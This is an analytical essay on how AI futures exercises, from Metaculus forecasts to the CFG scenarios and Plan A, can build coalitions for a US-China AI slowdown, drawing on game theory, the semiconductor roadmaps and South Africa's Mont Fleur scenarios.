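# AI futures exercises as coalition building: when shared visions create commitment and when they are mistaken for forecasts

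## Forecasts, explorations and visions of AI

A futures exercise is an organised attempt to describe one or more possible futures. Military planners and policy analysts took up the practice in the 1950s, and AI has lately become a common subject for it. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 computing papers from the past decade that used scenarios to think about new technologies. Of these, 21 dealt mainly with AI, and all but one of those 21 were from 2022 or later. Some people run futures exercises to estimate what will happen, and some to test a plan against futures they cannot rule out. Others already know which future they want and describe it to win over the people whose help they would need.

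### One sentence, three questions

Take the sentence "the US and China agree to slow AI development in 2029".

A forecast is a claim about how likely something is, and events will eventually show how good the claim was. By mid-2026, 144 volunteer forecasters on the site Metaculus had put the chance of a US-China agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029 at 9%. The wording of a question matters as much as its dates. In an earlier count, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) gave a treaty that merely "controls or monitors" AI development a 19% chance for 2030 and a 40% chance for 2040. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown, but the experts cited in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) did not expect the two presidents to agree to one. The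 governments did agree that month to a series of talks, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported. Those talks are not a slowdown, and a forecaster needs a question worded precisely enough to settle that in advance.

The same sentence with "suppose" in front of it becomes an exploratory scenario, a story of what could happen, which planners use to test their plans. *The future of AI*, published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, presents five such scenarios with two endings each. One of their building blocks is a binding agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, to restrict the development of the most powerful models. In the Diplomacy scenario, a major AI incident leads to a slowdown. In one ending, development continues under control, and in the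 other, the pause ends and competition resumes. A European official can ask which of today's policies would still make sense in both. CFG considered attaching likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it.

A vision, or normative scenario, describes what its authors think should happen, often with the steps that would lead there. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the research group AI Futures Project, calls for the US and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

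The three readings match the three questions in *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006), which sorts futures studies by what their users need to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how someone can reach a specific target. Sorting by question is useful because the same text, such as a dated, detailed story about a summit in Geneva, could answer any of the three.

How desirable the 2029 agreement is depends on how fast AI will advance, which is disputed. The agreement's advocates worry about superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every task. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts his median estimate for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028, according to the interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), and expects superintelligence within a few years unless governments step in. On his timeline, a 2029 deal would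 come at the last moment or too late. In CFG's slowest scenario, Plateau, AI runs into technical limits and talk of an arms race fades, so the United States and China have little to slow down. People with the same values can therefore want different agreements because they disagree about pace.

### Working backwards

Someone who wants the 2029 agreement has to work out what must come before it, usually by backcasting. Participants choose a desired future, ask what must be in place for it to exist, then what must be in place for that, and continue until they reach a step that somebody could start now. *An updated scenario typology* (Van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of POSSUM, a European project whose members set goals for sustainable transport in 2020 and then looked for strategies that could reach them.

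Applying the method to the US-China sentence soon leads to hardware. Neither government trusts the other, so each would want to check what the other's data centres are doing. The blogger Scott Alexander estimates in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. If it takes two years and the deal is to take effect in January 2029, engineers must start by January 2027. A funder can act on that date much more easily than on a probability of 9%.

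A group of Hungarian researchers tried backcasting on AI as a whole in the summer of 2022. Over two one-day workshops, people from business, universities and civil society described an ideal AI future and set goals for 2060, then worked out what would have to happen by 2050, 2040 and 2025. The date was deliberately distant so that participants could think past the constraints that would dominate a discussion of next year. The drawback is that a plan can set out every step even though nobody with the power to take those steps wants to.

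Backcasting is always normative because it starts from a preferred future, but a normative scenario can also run forwards, year by year from the present. Plan A does this, so its recommendation takes a form that readers know from forecasts. The field's terminology can also make the two hard to tell apart, since van Notten and colleagues use "forecasting" for any scenario that starts from the present and moves forward. One of their examples is a project with five different futures for Europe, which cannot all have been meant as predictions.

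### Plausible and probable

A story is plausible if it is coherent and could happen. It can still be improbable, especially if it has many steps. Suppose the 2029 agreement needs an American president who wants it, a Chinese leadership that accepts it, inspection technology that works, and domestic politics that let both sides sign. If each has a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones have come true, no step looks far-fetched, yet the probability of all four is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. The 60% is only illustrative, but Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A puts the chance of its plan or something like it in a similar range, at 5 to 20%.

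AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the plan as "plausible enough to aim for", which is consistent with a low chance of success. A person can sensibly work for an outcome with a 10% chance if the work raises the chance and the alternatives are worse. The low figure matters when deciding whether to prepare for the plan's failure as well.

Readers cannot work out odds from a set of plausible scenarios, as CFG's selection process shows. The team began with nine yes-or-no factors, such as whether AI agents can greatly speed up AI research, whether the US and China have launched rival national projects, and whether a multilateral agreement exists. These allow 512 combinations. The team went through pairs and triplets of factors and threw out those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, it excluded an arms race without automated AI research because governments would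 be unlikely to race for AI that was not improving itself. But it also left out a future it thought quite possible, in which powerful models circulate freely and no large-scale misuse follows, because it considered futures with misuse more useful to policymakers. The share of scenarios that end badly therefore reflects CFG's view of what officials need to think about, not the chance of a bad outcome.

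### What the authors want and who the authors are

Van Notten and colleagues treat being normative and being participatory as separate properties of an exercise, which may have either, both or neither. In a participatory exercise, people affected by the issue, or able to act on it, help to write the scenarios. A workshop full of people therefore need not be trying to agree on a goal, and a small team working at its desks may not be doing neutral analysis.

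AI futures exercises can be normative or not, and participatory or not, and all four combinations exist. The Hungarian workshops were both normative and participatory, since the panel supplied the vision and the researchers put it together and sent it back for correction. Plan A is normative but involved little participation, as it is a research team's own recommendation after a year's work. The first version of the UK government's exploratory scenarios was participatory but not normative. More than 70 experts contributed to it and voted on which five scenarios to keep. Its successor is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). *What 2026 Looks Like* is neither normative nor participatory. Kokotajlo wrote it in 2021 to set down, year by year, where he thought AI was heading.

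Both properties come in degrees. For participation, Barnett and colleagues borrow a four-level scale, in which organisers can consult people, include them, collaborate with them or let them own the result. CFG ranks low on this scale. Twenty outside experts commented on drafts, but the staff did the writing. None of the experts had direct ties to industry, because CFG wanted independence from commercial interests. Still, when experts objected to its assumption that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict, CFG added a second ending, a long stand-off.

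Norms are harder to measure, and van Notten and colleagues concede that one can reasonably call every scenario normative because it reflects its developers' values and interests. Barnett and colleagues quote a blunter verdict, that scenarios are "always selective and political". CFG's decision about freely circulating models supports both views. The distinction still holds, however, because the AI Futures Project asks people to want Plan A and help bring it about. CFG selected its futures with a purpose, but it does not ask anyone to do the same for Diplomacy.

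### Separate tests of success

Forecasts are judged by their accuracy. The 2025 part of the Metaculus question about a treaty closed with the answer "no", and the forecasters as a group scored 98.2 on a scale where 100 means complete confidence in what happened and 0 means a coin toss. A single result proves little, especially for an easy question. If forecasts are accurate, about nine of every hundred events given a 9% chance should happen, and checking this takes a long record.

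An exploratory scenario is useful if it helps people test their plans. If an official runs a cybersecurity budget through CFG's ten endings, finds that it fails in one and changes it, the exercise has worked, even if that ending never happens. In CFG's Plateau scenario, progress levels off during 2026. But the Government Office for Science cites figures showing that the software tasks leading models could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes of work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Plateau would have been wrong as a forecast, but CFG did not present it as one, and the growth only means that planners now have less reason to spend time on it. Van Notten and colleagues note that some organisers of exploratory exercises even discard the scenarios at the end, because their purpose was to prompt thinking.

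The third test applies to exercises meant to build a coalition by getting actors with different interests to coordinate on some shared actions. Such an exercise succeeds if it leads participants to make commitments they would not otherwise have made. A commitment is a stated or institutional undertaking that makes it harder to change course later. Both parts of the test are hard to meet. Two chief executives who call for a slowdown have not yet bound themselves to much. The calls and the US-China dialogue of September 2026 came about two months after Plan A, but this timing does not establish that Plan A contributed to them. To credit it, one would have to learn from the people involved what they would have done without it.

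A vision can succeed by this test without coming true. If a coalition formed around a vision of a slowdown in 2029 but instead obtained shared inspection rules in 2031, the exercise might still have been worthwhile even though the vision failed as a forecast.

### One document, several purposes

Börjeson and colleagues observe that one study can contain several types of scenario, and in practice many studies do. Sometimes a sponsor asks for another type. Researchers studying the future of Dutch spatial planning presented three descriptive scenarios to the minister who had commissioned them, and she asked for a fourth that included her ministry's current strategy. Van Notten and colleagues judge that this addition made the study somewhat less exploratory.

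Other teams deliberately mix purposes. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, ran a workshop that addressed all three of Börjeson's questions. It combined four possible states of the world in 2030 with probability forecasts to find the actions most likely to lead towards a good future.

Plan A mixes vision and forecast in a single story. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains that the American government makes only good choices because the authors decided it would, while every other government behaves as the authors expect it really would. A critic who objects that no president would do this is disputing an assumption the authors never offered as a prediction, although the objection does count against the plan's chances. But if a critic argues that China would refuse, that disputes a forecast the authors do stand behind,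 and the critic deserves an answer supported by evidence.

People can remain confused for decades about how to judge a document. In *The field of scenarios*, Goeminne and Mutombo attribute the distrust of *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report based on a computer model of the world economy and its resources, largely to a misreading of its purpose. The curves described where the world was heading if nothing profound changed, and the report's main effect, in their view, was to start a debate about population, resources and ecological balance. That is a fair defence against readers who took the curves for prophecy, but a conditional projection can still be wrong when its condition holds, even if it starts a lively debate.

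The opposite error is to trust a recommendation because the people making it have forecast well. Alexander introduces Plan A by praising the accuracy of Kokotajlo's earlier predictions and the fame of *AI 2027*, the forecast that largely the same team published in April 2025. That record is some reason to trust the team on how fast AI will improve, but it is much weaker evidence that Americans and Chinese ought to want the future the team has chosen.

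## How a shared scenario can produce commitment

Imagining a treaty in a futures exercise does not commit anyone to it. The exercise can change what a government or company does only if participants leave with something they did not have before, such as some trust in an opponent or the knowledge that a competitor would accept inspections if everyone else did.

Adam Kahane, who facilitates such exercises, sets out five steps in *Transformative scenario planning* (2012). A team from across the whole system comes together, observes what is happening, constructs stories about what could happen, works out what can and must be done, and acts. Ordinary scenario planning, which Kahane calls adaptive, aims to understand the situation better. According to Solving for Pattern's *Adam Kahane's whole system transformation* (2013), Kahane thinks this is not enough and also wants participants to form new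 relationships with each other and new intentions to change the system. By his own account, some teams changed their situation and others failed to.

In the 1980s, Ben Martin and John Irvine, who studied how countries set research priorities, produced an overlapping list. They credited technology foresight with five benefits, the "five Cs": communication between groups that seldom meet, concentration on the longer term, coordination of the groups' plans, some consensus about the future they want, and commitment to act on the results. An exercise can produce the first four without producing commitment.

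### From the guest list to the undertaking

A foundation that wanted AI companies, chipmakers and several governments to accept inspections of large data centres would first have to decide whom to invite. In *First Step*, a chapter of his book, Kahane asks for people who want to influence the system and who, together, are able to. Here that means people who run data centres, people who could write the inspection rules, and anyone who could block those rules. The consultancy Reos Partners recommends the method for people who need each other's cooperation but do not trust each other enough to work together. According to an extract from Kahane in Ethik und Militär (2018), the organisers of South Africa's Mont Fleur scenarios chose current and potential leaders from across the emerging political and economic system.

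Organisers can gauge a company's interest from its reply to the invitation. A company that sends its head of infrastructure for three days has shown more interest than one that sends a press officer. Organisers can learn more by interviewing members one at a time before they meet, a method listed on Kahane's *Resources* page. The usual mistake at this stage is to invite friends, who agree quickly but don't have the authority to open a data centre to an inspector.

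Next the team needs a diagnosis. Kahane writes that domestic and foreign actors in Zimbabwe had entirely different views of what was going on and why, which led to years of polarisation and stagnation. *Second Step* asks only for a "rough shared understanding", which participants can build by commissioning research or by going to look at things together. In the inspection example, an engineer could take officials round a site and show them what they can and can't learn about the chips' work from a meter on the power supply. By the end, the group should have some common vocabulary. They might, for example, define a "large data centre" by a particular number of chips, so that two people who favour inspecting large data centres mean the same thing.

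A group in a hurry may pick words that everyone can accept because they mean so little. Rydin quotes a critic who calls "sustainable development" a "political fudge", vague enough for conflicting parties to adopt without losing credibility. Vagueness is sometimes useful because it keeps people in the discussion who would otherwise leave. But a government that signs up to "appropriate transparency" has told the others almost nothing about what it will do.

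When participants write a scenario together, they have to clarify vague terms. Suppose the draft says that companies hand over their chip inventories in 2028, and one company's lawyer changes "inventories" to "totals". The other participants now know how much that company is willing to disclose, possibly before its own board has discussed the matter.

The more common argument for writing together is that people act on what they feel they own. Persson, Amann and colleagues cite earlier work on this in *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, and complain that experts usually write the scenarios out of participants' sight. They tried to improve on this in a workshop with ten managers from a Swedish municipal energy and environmental company. Two groups each chose one direction for each of seven trends in recycling, such as cheap or expensive energy, and ChatGPT then wrote the stories while the managers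 listened to a presentation. That may be enough for a company planning its recycling, but a coalition would miss the most useful part, arguing over the wording. The researchers also worried that participants might become so attached to their own scenario that they would discard the alternatives, and they designed a follow-up survey partly to check for this.

Publication is optional in Kahane's method, but a coalition usually needs it because its members are rarely all in the room. When a scenario is published with names on it, each participant knows that the others know what they have endorsed, and outsiders have a text to quote. Outsiders who take up the story can then become part of what the political scientist Maarten Hajer calls a "discourse coalition", a group of actors who share a story about a problem even if they have different interests and have never met. According to the summary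 in Hudson's *Discourse Coalitions*, such a coalition makes its story last by building it into institutions, and policy changes when a new story becomes dominant.

Hajer's main example is "ecological modernisation", a way of talking about the environment that made environmental management look like a "positive sum game", according to the abstract of *The Politics of Environmental Discourse*. An industry ministry and a conservation group could both use such language without giving up what they wanted. Hajer applies two tests to a story's success. People must have to use the story to be taken seriously, and it must have entered the routines of the organisations that deal with the problem. A story can pass the first test and fail the second. The inspection story would do so if every minister at a summit spoke of "verified" AI development while no inspectorate had a budget. Routines can also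 be slow to change. In the acid rain controversy in Britain, the subject of Hajer's *Acid rain in Great Britain* (1995), the government long denied that sulphur dioxide from its coal-fired power stations was damaging the environment abroad, despite an international outcry.

The last step is action, which *Fifth Step* says can include campaigns, publications, institutions and legislation. Kahane warns that organisers generally cannot plan these actions in advance, and that the people who carry them out may not see them as part of the scenario project. This is realistic, but it also makes it easy to claim credit for a law passed three years later, whether or not the project contributed to it. A foundation that wants inspections could set a tougher standard by asking who has agreed to do what by when, and what they would lose by backing out.

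### When belief in others is enough

These steps mostly change what participants believe about each other. That can be enough to produce commitment in an assurance game, where each actor wants to join if enough others do, but nobody wants to join alone.

Suppose a company that joins the inspection scheme gains 10 if enough others join. Either way, it loses 3 in staff time and secrecy. Let q be its estimate of the probability that enough others will join. Joining is then worth 10q − 3 on average. Staying out is worth 0, so the company joins when q is above 0.3.

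Joining is worth −1 when q is 0.2 and +1 when q is 0.4. A public exercise that raises q from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore changes the decision, even though the costs, benefits and inspection technology stay the same.

Making the exercise public helps because it can raise every company's q at the same time. Suppose ten companies face these numbers. If each starts at 0.2, they all stay out, which confirms their low expectations of each other. If each starts at 0.4, they all join and learn that their estimates were too low. Both outcomes are stable, so companies that would all prefer the second can remain in the first for years.

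A company can join without thinking that the final goal is likely. The 10 can be an average: for example, once enough companies have joined, the scheme might have a one in ten chance of preventing a disaster that would cost the company 100. A company with a q of 0.4 then puts the chance of full success at 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%, and still joins. So the low odds that Plan A gives for its own success are not in themselves an obstacle to a coalition.

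A conditional promise is worth making at any q above zero. If the company says "we will join once enough others have signed", it gives up the 3 only when it also gets the 10, so the promise is worth 7q. Many treaties work this way, taking effect only after a set number of countries have ratified them. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar point about two states in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on a possible US-China race to superintelligence. They argue that if one state credibly commits to cooperate on condition that the other does, the other has a reason to commit as well. Participants can all think a deal unlikely and still reach one, as long as each learns that the others would sign if they felt safe doing so.

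The coalition therefore needs evidence that others are willing to join, such as a list of companies and the conditions each has set. A moving story in which the coalition succeeds doesn't provide that evidence. Organisers may be tempted to exaggerate others' willingness, and in an assurance game the exaggeration can come true if everyone believes it. If only half believe it, they each lose 3 and get nothing in return, and the next exercise starts with a lower q.

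Promises also have to be strong enough for what is at stake. Katzke and Futerman describe a public statement as a relatively weak commitment device, since a state that breaks its word loses little besides some credibility. When a state's survival is at risk, they think no realistic promise between states can change the calculation. They rely on verification instead. Inspections don't change the payoffs, but they would let each side see the other cheat and respond, so neither gains by cheating.

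Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors have to see enough to confirm compliance without seeing so much that they endanger the inspected state's security. This balance is hardest to strike when a technology is used throughout the economy and its military and civilian uses look alike. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general has both properties, so they do not expect arms control for it to succeed. They think arms control would be easier for a project to build superintelligence, because the project would need enormous data centres that other countries could spot. They add that this could change if developers learn to train across many sites or with far less computing power. A scenario workshop can help the parties find out what they would be willing to show each other, but it cannot make the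 inspections work.

### Why a vision cannot stop free riding

Safety usually benefits companies that stay out as well as those that join. If inspections prevent an AI disaster, they prevent it for everybody, including a company that refused to let the inspectors in. We can therefore assume that outsiders receive 8 when enough others join, instead of nothing as before.

| | Enough others join | Too few others join |
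|---|---|---|
| Join | 10 − 3 = 7 | −3 |
| Stay out, if only members benefit | 0 | 0 |
| Stay out, if outsiders benefit too | 8 | 0 |

Joining is still worth 10q − 3, but staying out is now worth 8q. The company joins only if q(10 − 8) is greater than 3, which would require q to be above 1.5, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Even a company that is certain the others will join gets 7 by joining and 8 by staying out, so reassuring it about the others does not help.

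A shared vision can therefore solve an assurance problem but not a free-rider problem. To deal with free riders, someone has to change the payoffs. If members could agree to sell advanced chips only to each other, and this cut the outsiders' share from 8 to 4, a company would join whenever q(10 − 4) > 3, or q > 0.5. An exercise could then influence the company's decision again. A good scenario might explain such a rule, but the rule only works once someone enforces it.

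Free riding is a more serious problem with some participants than others, because a participant can free ride only if the others can succeed without it. The US and China could not free ride on a slowdown between the two of them, since it would not exist if either stayed out. In an agreement among 20 countries, a small country could reasonably think that its absence would make no difference. The same story about the same treaty could therefore be useful in Washington and Beijing but have no effect on a mid-sized country that is content to leave the work to them.

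### A timetable for the chip industry

Semiconductor firms came to work toward a shared future that began as a forecast. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for at least ten years. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to about two years. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, argues that Moore's law was really several laws that replaced each other, and that it looked accurate because people kept revising it. Moore said of the 1975 version, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it." As the law's reputation grew, however, firms began to build their production schedules around it.

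In the 1990s the American industry turned the trend into a joint plan, as Spencer and Seidel describe in *International Technology Roadmaps*. In April 1991 nearly 100 people from chipmakers, suppliers, universities and government met in North Carolina to ask whether the industry could reach a particular manufacturing process by 2000, about one generation ahead of existing forecasts. The meeting's report persuaded much of the industry that it could go faster, but firms were unsure whether doing so would be profitable.

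About 200 people met again in Texas in November 1992, this time for three days and with a 15-year horizon. Eleven working groups debated drafts in alternating separate and joint sessions. The joint sessions were needed because a group planning lithography, the printing of circuit patterns, could not settle its dates without the group planning the wiring. The groups debated any remaining disagreements in front of everyone at the final session. They also divided up the cost of a finished square centimetre of chip, allotting 35% to lithography.

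For the 1994 roadmap, nearly 300 participants worked from the assumption that chips would become four times as complex every three years for another 15 years. This was the most important number in the roadmap. Many experts doubted that the old pace would continue, but the coordinators kept it, partly because the participants could not agree on how much slower progress would be.

A company that makes lithography equipment must start work years before anyone can use the machine. It loses its investment if the chipmakers are not ready to buy, or if another supplier has not finished the materials the machine needs. Such a company could learn from the roadmap when everyone else expected to be ready, and this kind of assurance raises q. Firms used the roadmap to set their development plans, and the US government used it to help decide which semiconductor research to fund. Free riding was probably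 a smaller problem here than it would be for AI safety, because a supplier that ignored the dates risked losing the sale.

SEMATECH, a research consortium that the Defense Department had helped to fund, wanted new generations of manufacturing technology every two years instead of every three. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) reports that the 1994 roadmap still used a three-year interval, but the next generation arrived a year early and the 1997 roadmap adopted the two-year interval. Adjusted for quality, microprocessor prices fell by about 40% a year between 1991 and 1995 and by about 62% a year between 1995 and 1999. The 1994 timetable proved wrong as a prediction within a few years because some of the people behind it were trying to beat it.

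It is hard to say how much of the acceleration the roadmaps caused. Flamm thinks the open coordination was significant, but he also says worldwide competition was pushing firms the same way. Mollick considers foreign competition critical to keeping up the pace in an earlier period. Flamm had helped devise the policy of opening the consortium to foreign firms, and Spencer had run SEMATECH, so neither was a detached observer. The roadmaps also did not serve everyone equally. Lécuyer, in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), writes that Intel could keep up with Moore's law only if other companies developed the materials and equipment it needed. Moore and his associates therefore promoted the law and set up the roadmaps, which helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

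Flamm also mentions repeated calls to slow down the two-year cycle, because it was expensive and a longer one would have been more profitable. The calls failed because no firm was willing to slow down while there was a decent chance its rivals would keep going and reach the market first. Each firm knew from the roadmap how fast the others meant to go. It could use that information on its own to speed up, but before slowing down it needed assurance that the others would too, and nobody was providing that.

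### Stories that bring about a race

Stories can lower q as well as raise it. In a hypothetical example from Katzke and Futerman, the US will soon be able to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the US holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares above all about its own survival will take the 10% risk to avoid the 20% one.

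In this example, the US would hold back if it put the chance of China going ahead below 10%. A credible assurance that lowered its estimate from 20% to 5% would lead it to hold back instead of going ahead. A speech about China's determination to win could raise the estimate to 40%. Chinese officials can read that speech too, and they will conclude that the US is going ahead. If they then start their own project, the speech's claim about China will be true, even if it was false when the speech was given.

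Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this concern in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), when the technology was far weaker. They distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from those of an actual race, which included cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict, and they suggested looking for ways of talking about AI that would encourage collaboration. They thought the race talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. The think tank CNAS (2019) later argued that each country was in less danger from falling behind than from "the perception of a race" leading everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

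More recent critics have looked at who tells the story and why. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2017 Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in government money to compete. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.) One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the story also weakens regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle". It cites Senator Ted Cruz, who argued that the way to beat China was to innovate faster and avoid burdening developers with European-style rules.

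The critics also doubt that China was running the race Washington described. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government had made no concerted move to centralise computing power. The heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but they have much less money than their American competitors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the conclusion some draw from this, that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

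This evidence is useful but limited. Published plans show a government's priorities when it wrote them, but they would not reveal a secret project or a change of mind. The Transformer article also draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two are not independent sources. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which also quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, makes an argument that holds despite these limits, which is that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the race story takes hold. An essay collection from Cambridge University's AI & Geopolitics Project makes a similar argument. According to Computer Weekly, the contributors think the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling.

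There is a little direct evidence of harm. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai when the US published its Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the US is in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark from one meeting, but it illustrates the mechanism well. People who might have argued for restraint in Beijing had lost their best argument, that the Americans might show restraint too.

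### When the race is real

People who favour racing can reasonably reply that if a rival is going to build superintelligence whatever anyone else does, a low q is correct, and a country that holds back puts itself at a disadvantage for no benefit. According to Katzke and Futerman, advocates of an American project think that attempts at cooperation may be "dangerously naive". If the race is real, silence would not end it, and would leave governments without defences or any reason to negotiate. Katzke and Futerman quote Allan Krass, who wrote of nuclear weapons that verification rests on "a mutually shared recognition of the futility and danger of the arms race". People can hardly share that recognition if nobody is allowed to say that there is a race.

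Whether a side does better by holding back depends largely on what it would gain by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman's illustration gives each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. As their text describes the game, a side that races alone gets 2, and the other side gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, so inspections could be far from perfect and still give each side enough confidence to hold back.

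Now suppose a government believes it could control superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else, and so values racing alone at 15. It will race even if it is sure that the rival will not. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which reassurance cannot solve. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the beliefs behind that value. They doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, and they think racing would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe, partly by making safety research less likely to work. An article in Time similarly objects that the AI itself may win the race.

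A scenario can also influence this judgement. If officials read a convincing story in which the country that wins the race then loses control of its own system, some of them may come to value racing alone at 2 instead of 15. Unlike reassurance, this effect can work on officials who trust the rival no more than before. They would need evidence about how controllable such systems are to know whether the change is justified, and the story cannot provide it.

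Talk of an AI race with China often combines two separate claims. The first is that China is building powerful AI as fast as it can, and the second is that it would continue even if the US verifiably stopped. Only the second is about China's willingness to stop, and the first is poor evidence for it. Both sides race in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would continue even if the other stopped. They also race in an assurance game, where each would stop if the other did, when neither trusts the other. Making offers and seeing what the other side says about inspections would provide better evidence. The US-China talks announced in September 2026 could give both governments a chance to do that.

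A warning about a race can have opposite effects. Readers who conclude that the rival cannot be stopped will want to go faster, and the warning may come true. Readers who instead conclude that the rival is also frightened and would accept a deal it could verify may start negotiating, and the predicted race may never happen. The warning would then count as a poor forecast even though it had done some good.

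## What earlier civic and technology exercises achieved

People who promote scenario exercises as a way to build coalitions usually begin with South Africa, where several future office-holders wrote stories about the country's prospects shortly before apartheid ended. Adam Kahane facilitated that exercise, which inspired one in Colombia. He or his firm, Reos Partners, later worked on the Colombian exercise, a second South African exercise and a study of drug policy in the Americas. Much of the evidence therefore comes from one practitioner's projects, and often from his own accounts of them. The British government's Technology Foresight programme provides a comparison from outside this group of projects.

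### Mont Fleur

In mid-1991 Pieter le Roux, an economist at the University of the Western Cape, was asked to organise a conference on South Africa's economic future. Nelson Mandela had left prison the year before, and the white government had begun to negotiate with the African National Congress (ANC) and other movements it had recently legalised. According to Dale Williams on Thought Leader, a South African blog site, le Roux doubted the value of another conference where delegates would restate their positions, so he ran a scenario exercise instead. The Swiss Development Agency and the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German political foundation, paid for it.

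Le Roux and the political scientist Vincent Maphai brought together 22 politicians, trade unionists, academics and business people. They came as individuals, so they did not have to defend a party line. No one from the Inkatha Freedom Party, a rival of the ANC, took part.

The team met three times, for three days each, between September 1991 and March 1992. Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios*, which reprints the team's 1992 newspaper supplement with a later introduction by Kahane, reports that members proposed 30 stories and dropped those they could not defend as plausible, including one in which the Chinese Red Army helped to liberate the country. They kept four. In Ostrich, negotiations produce no settlement and the government tries to carry on without the liberation movements. In Lame Duck, there is a settlement, but the transition drags on, and vetoes and compromises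 paralyse the new government. In Icarus, the transition is quick, but the new government spends more than the economy can bear and the economy crashes. Democracy and growth advance together only in Flight of the Flamingos, which requires a settlement, a quick transition and sustainable spending.

The supplement presents these as possible futures, not blueprints. Still, three of the four are warnings, and the team clearly hoped for the fourth.

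The team presented the scenarios to more than 50 groups, including the national executives of the ANC and the Pan Africanist Congress, another liberation movement. People outside the team began using the scenarios' names. In a Sunday sermon, one preacher encouraged the congregation to be Flamingos, and President F.W. de Klerk said, "I am not an Ostrich."

Kahane makes fairly modest claims for Mont Fleur in his introduction. He writes that it did not resolve the crisis, and that it was one of dozens of forums that together gave South Africans a common vocabulary. The team agreed mainly on what would not work, such as armed revolution or continued minority rule. He also thinks people spoke freely because they were only telling stories, not making commitments. If so, any commitments had to come later, from something other than the storytelling.

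### Did Icarus change economic policy?

In *Learning from Experience*, Kahane (2010) makes the stronger claim that Mont Fleur helped change the ANC's economic thinking and avert an economic disaster. In his account, most ANC leaders then believed that South Africa was rich and that a new government could simply redistribute the money. Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, the party's two top economists, had been on the Mont Fleur team and presented the Icarus scenario to the leadership. When some objected, Joe Slovo, chairman of the Communist Party, urged them to take it seriously because he had seen socialist programmes fail elsewhere. Manuel became finance minister in 1996, the year the government adopted a strict budget policy known as GEAR, and Mboweni became governor of the central bank in 1999.

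Mboweni and Manuel both remembered the Mont Fleur exercise. Mboweni told the bankers at his inauguration, "We are not Icarus", and Manuel said in 2000 that he could still close his eyes and recite the scenarios. But Manuel also said that the route from Mont Fleur to GEAR was "not a straight line".

The best-documented step in the Mont Fleur story involves government statistics rather than a scenario. Derek Keys, a businessman who had joined de Klerk's cabinet, showed the group slides on the economy that he had just presented to his cabinet colleagues. The figures were much worse than the group had expected. Manuel took them to Mandela, who told a newspaper about a week later that the deadlock in the negotiations had to end, or a democratic government would inherit an economy it could not repair. Because he gave that interview in the same month, it is better evidence than a recollection eight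 years later. However, Mandela concluded that delay would be ruinous, which is closer to the warning in the Ostrich scenario than to the one in Icarus.

Mont Fleur at least gave Keys and Manuel a reason to talk. Manuel later said the conversation was important because the team was trying to understand Icarus. Accounts of the setting differ. Kahane places it at the team's fourth workshop, although the team's supplement lists only three. Nick Segal, who researched South Africa's scenario exercises, places it after a presentation to cabinet ministers.

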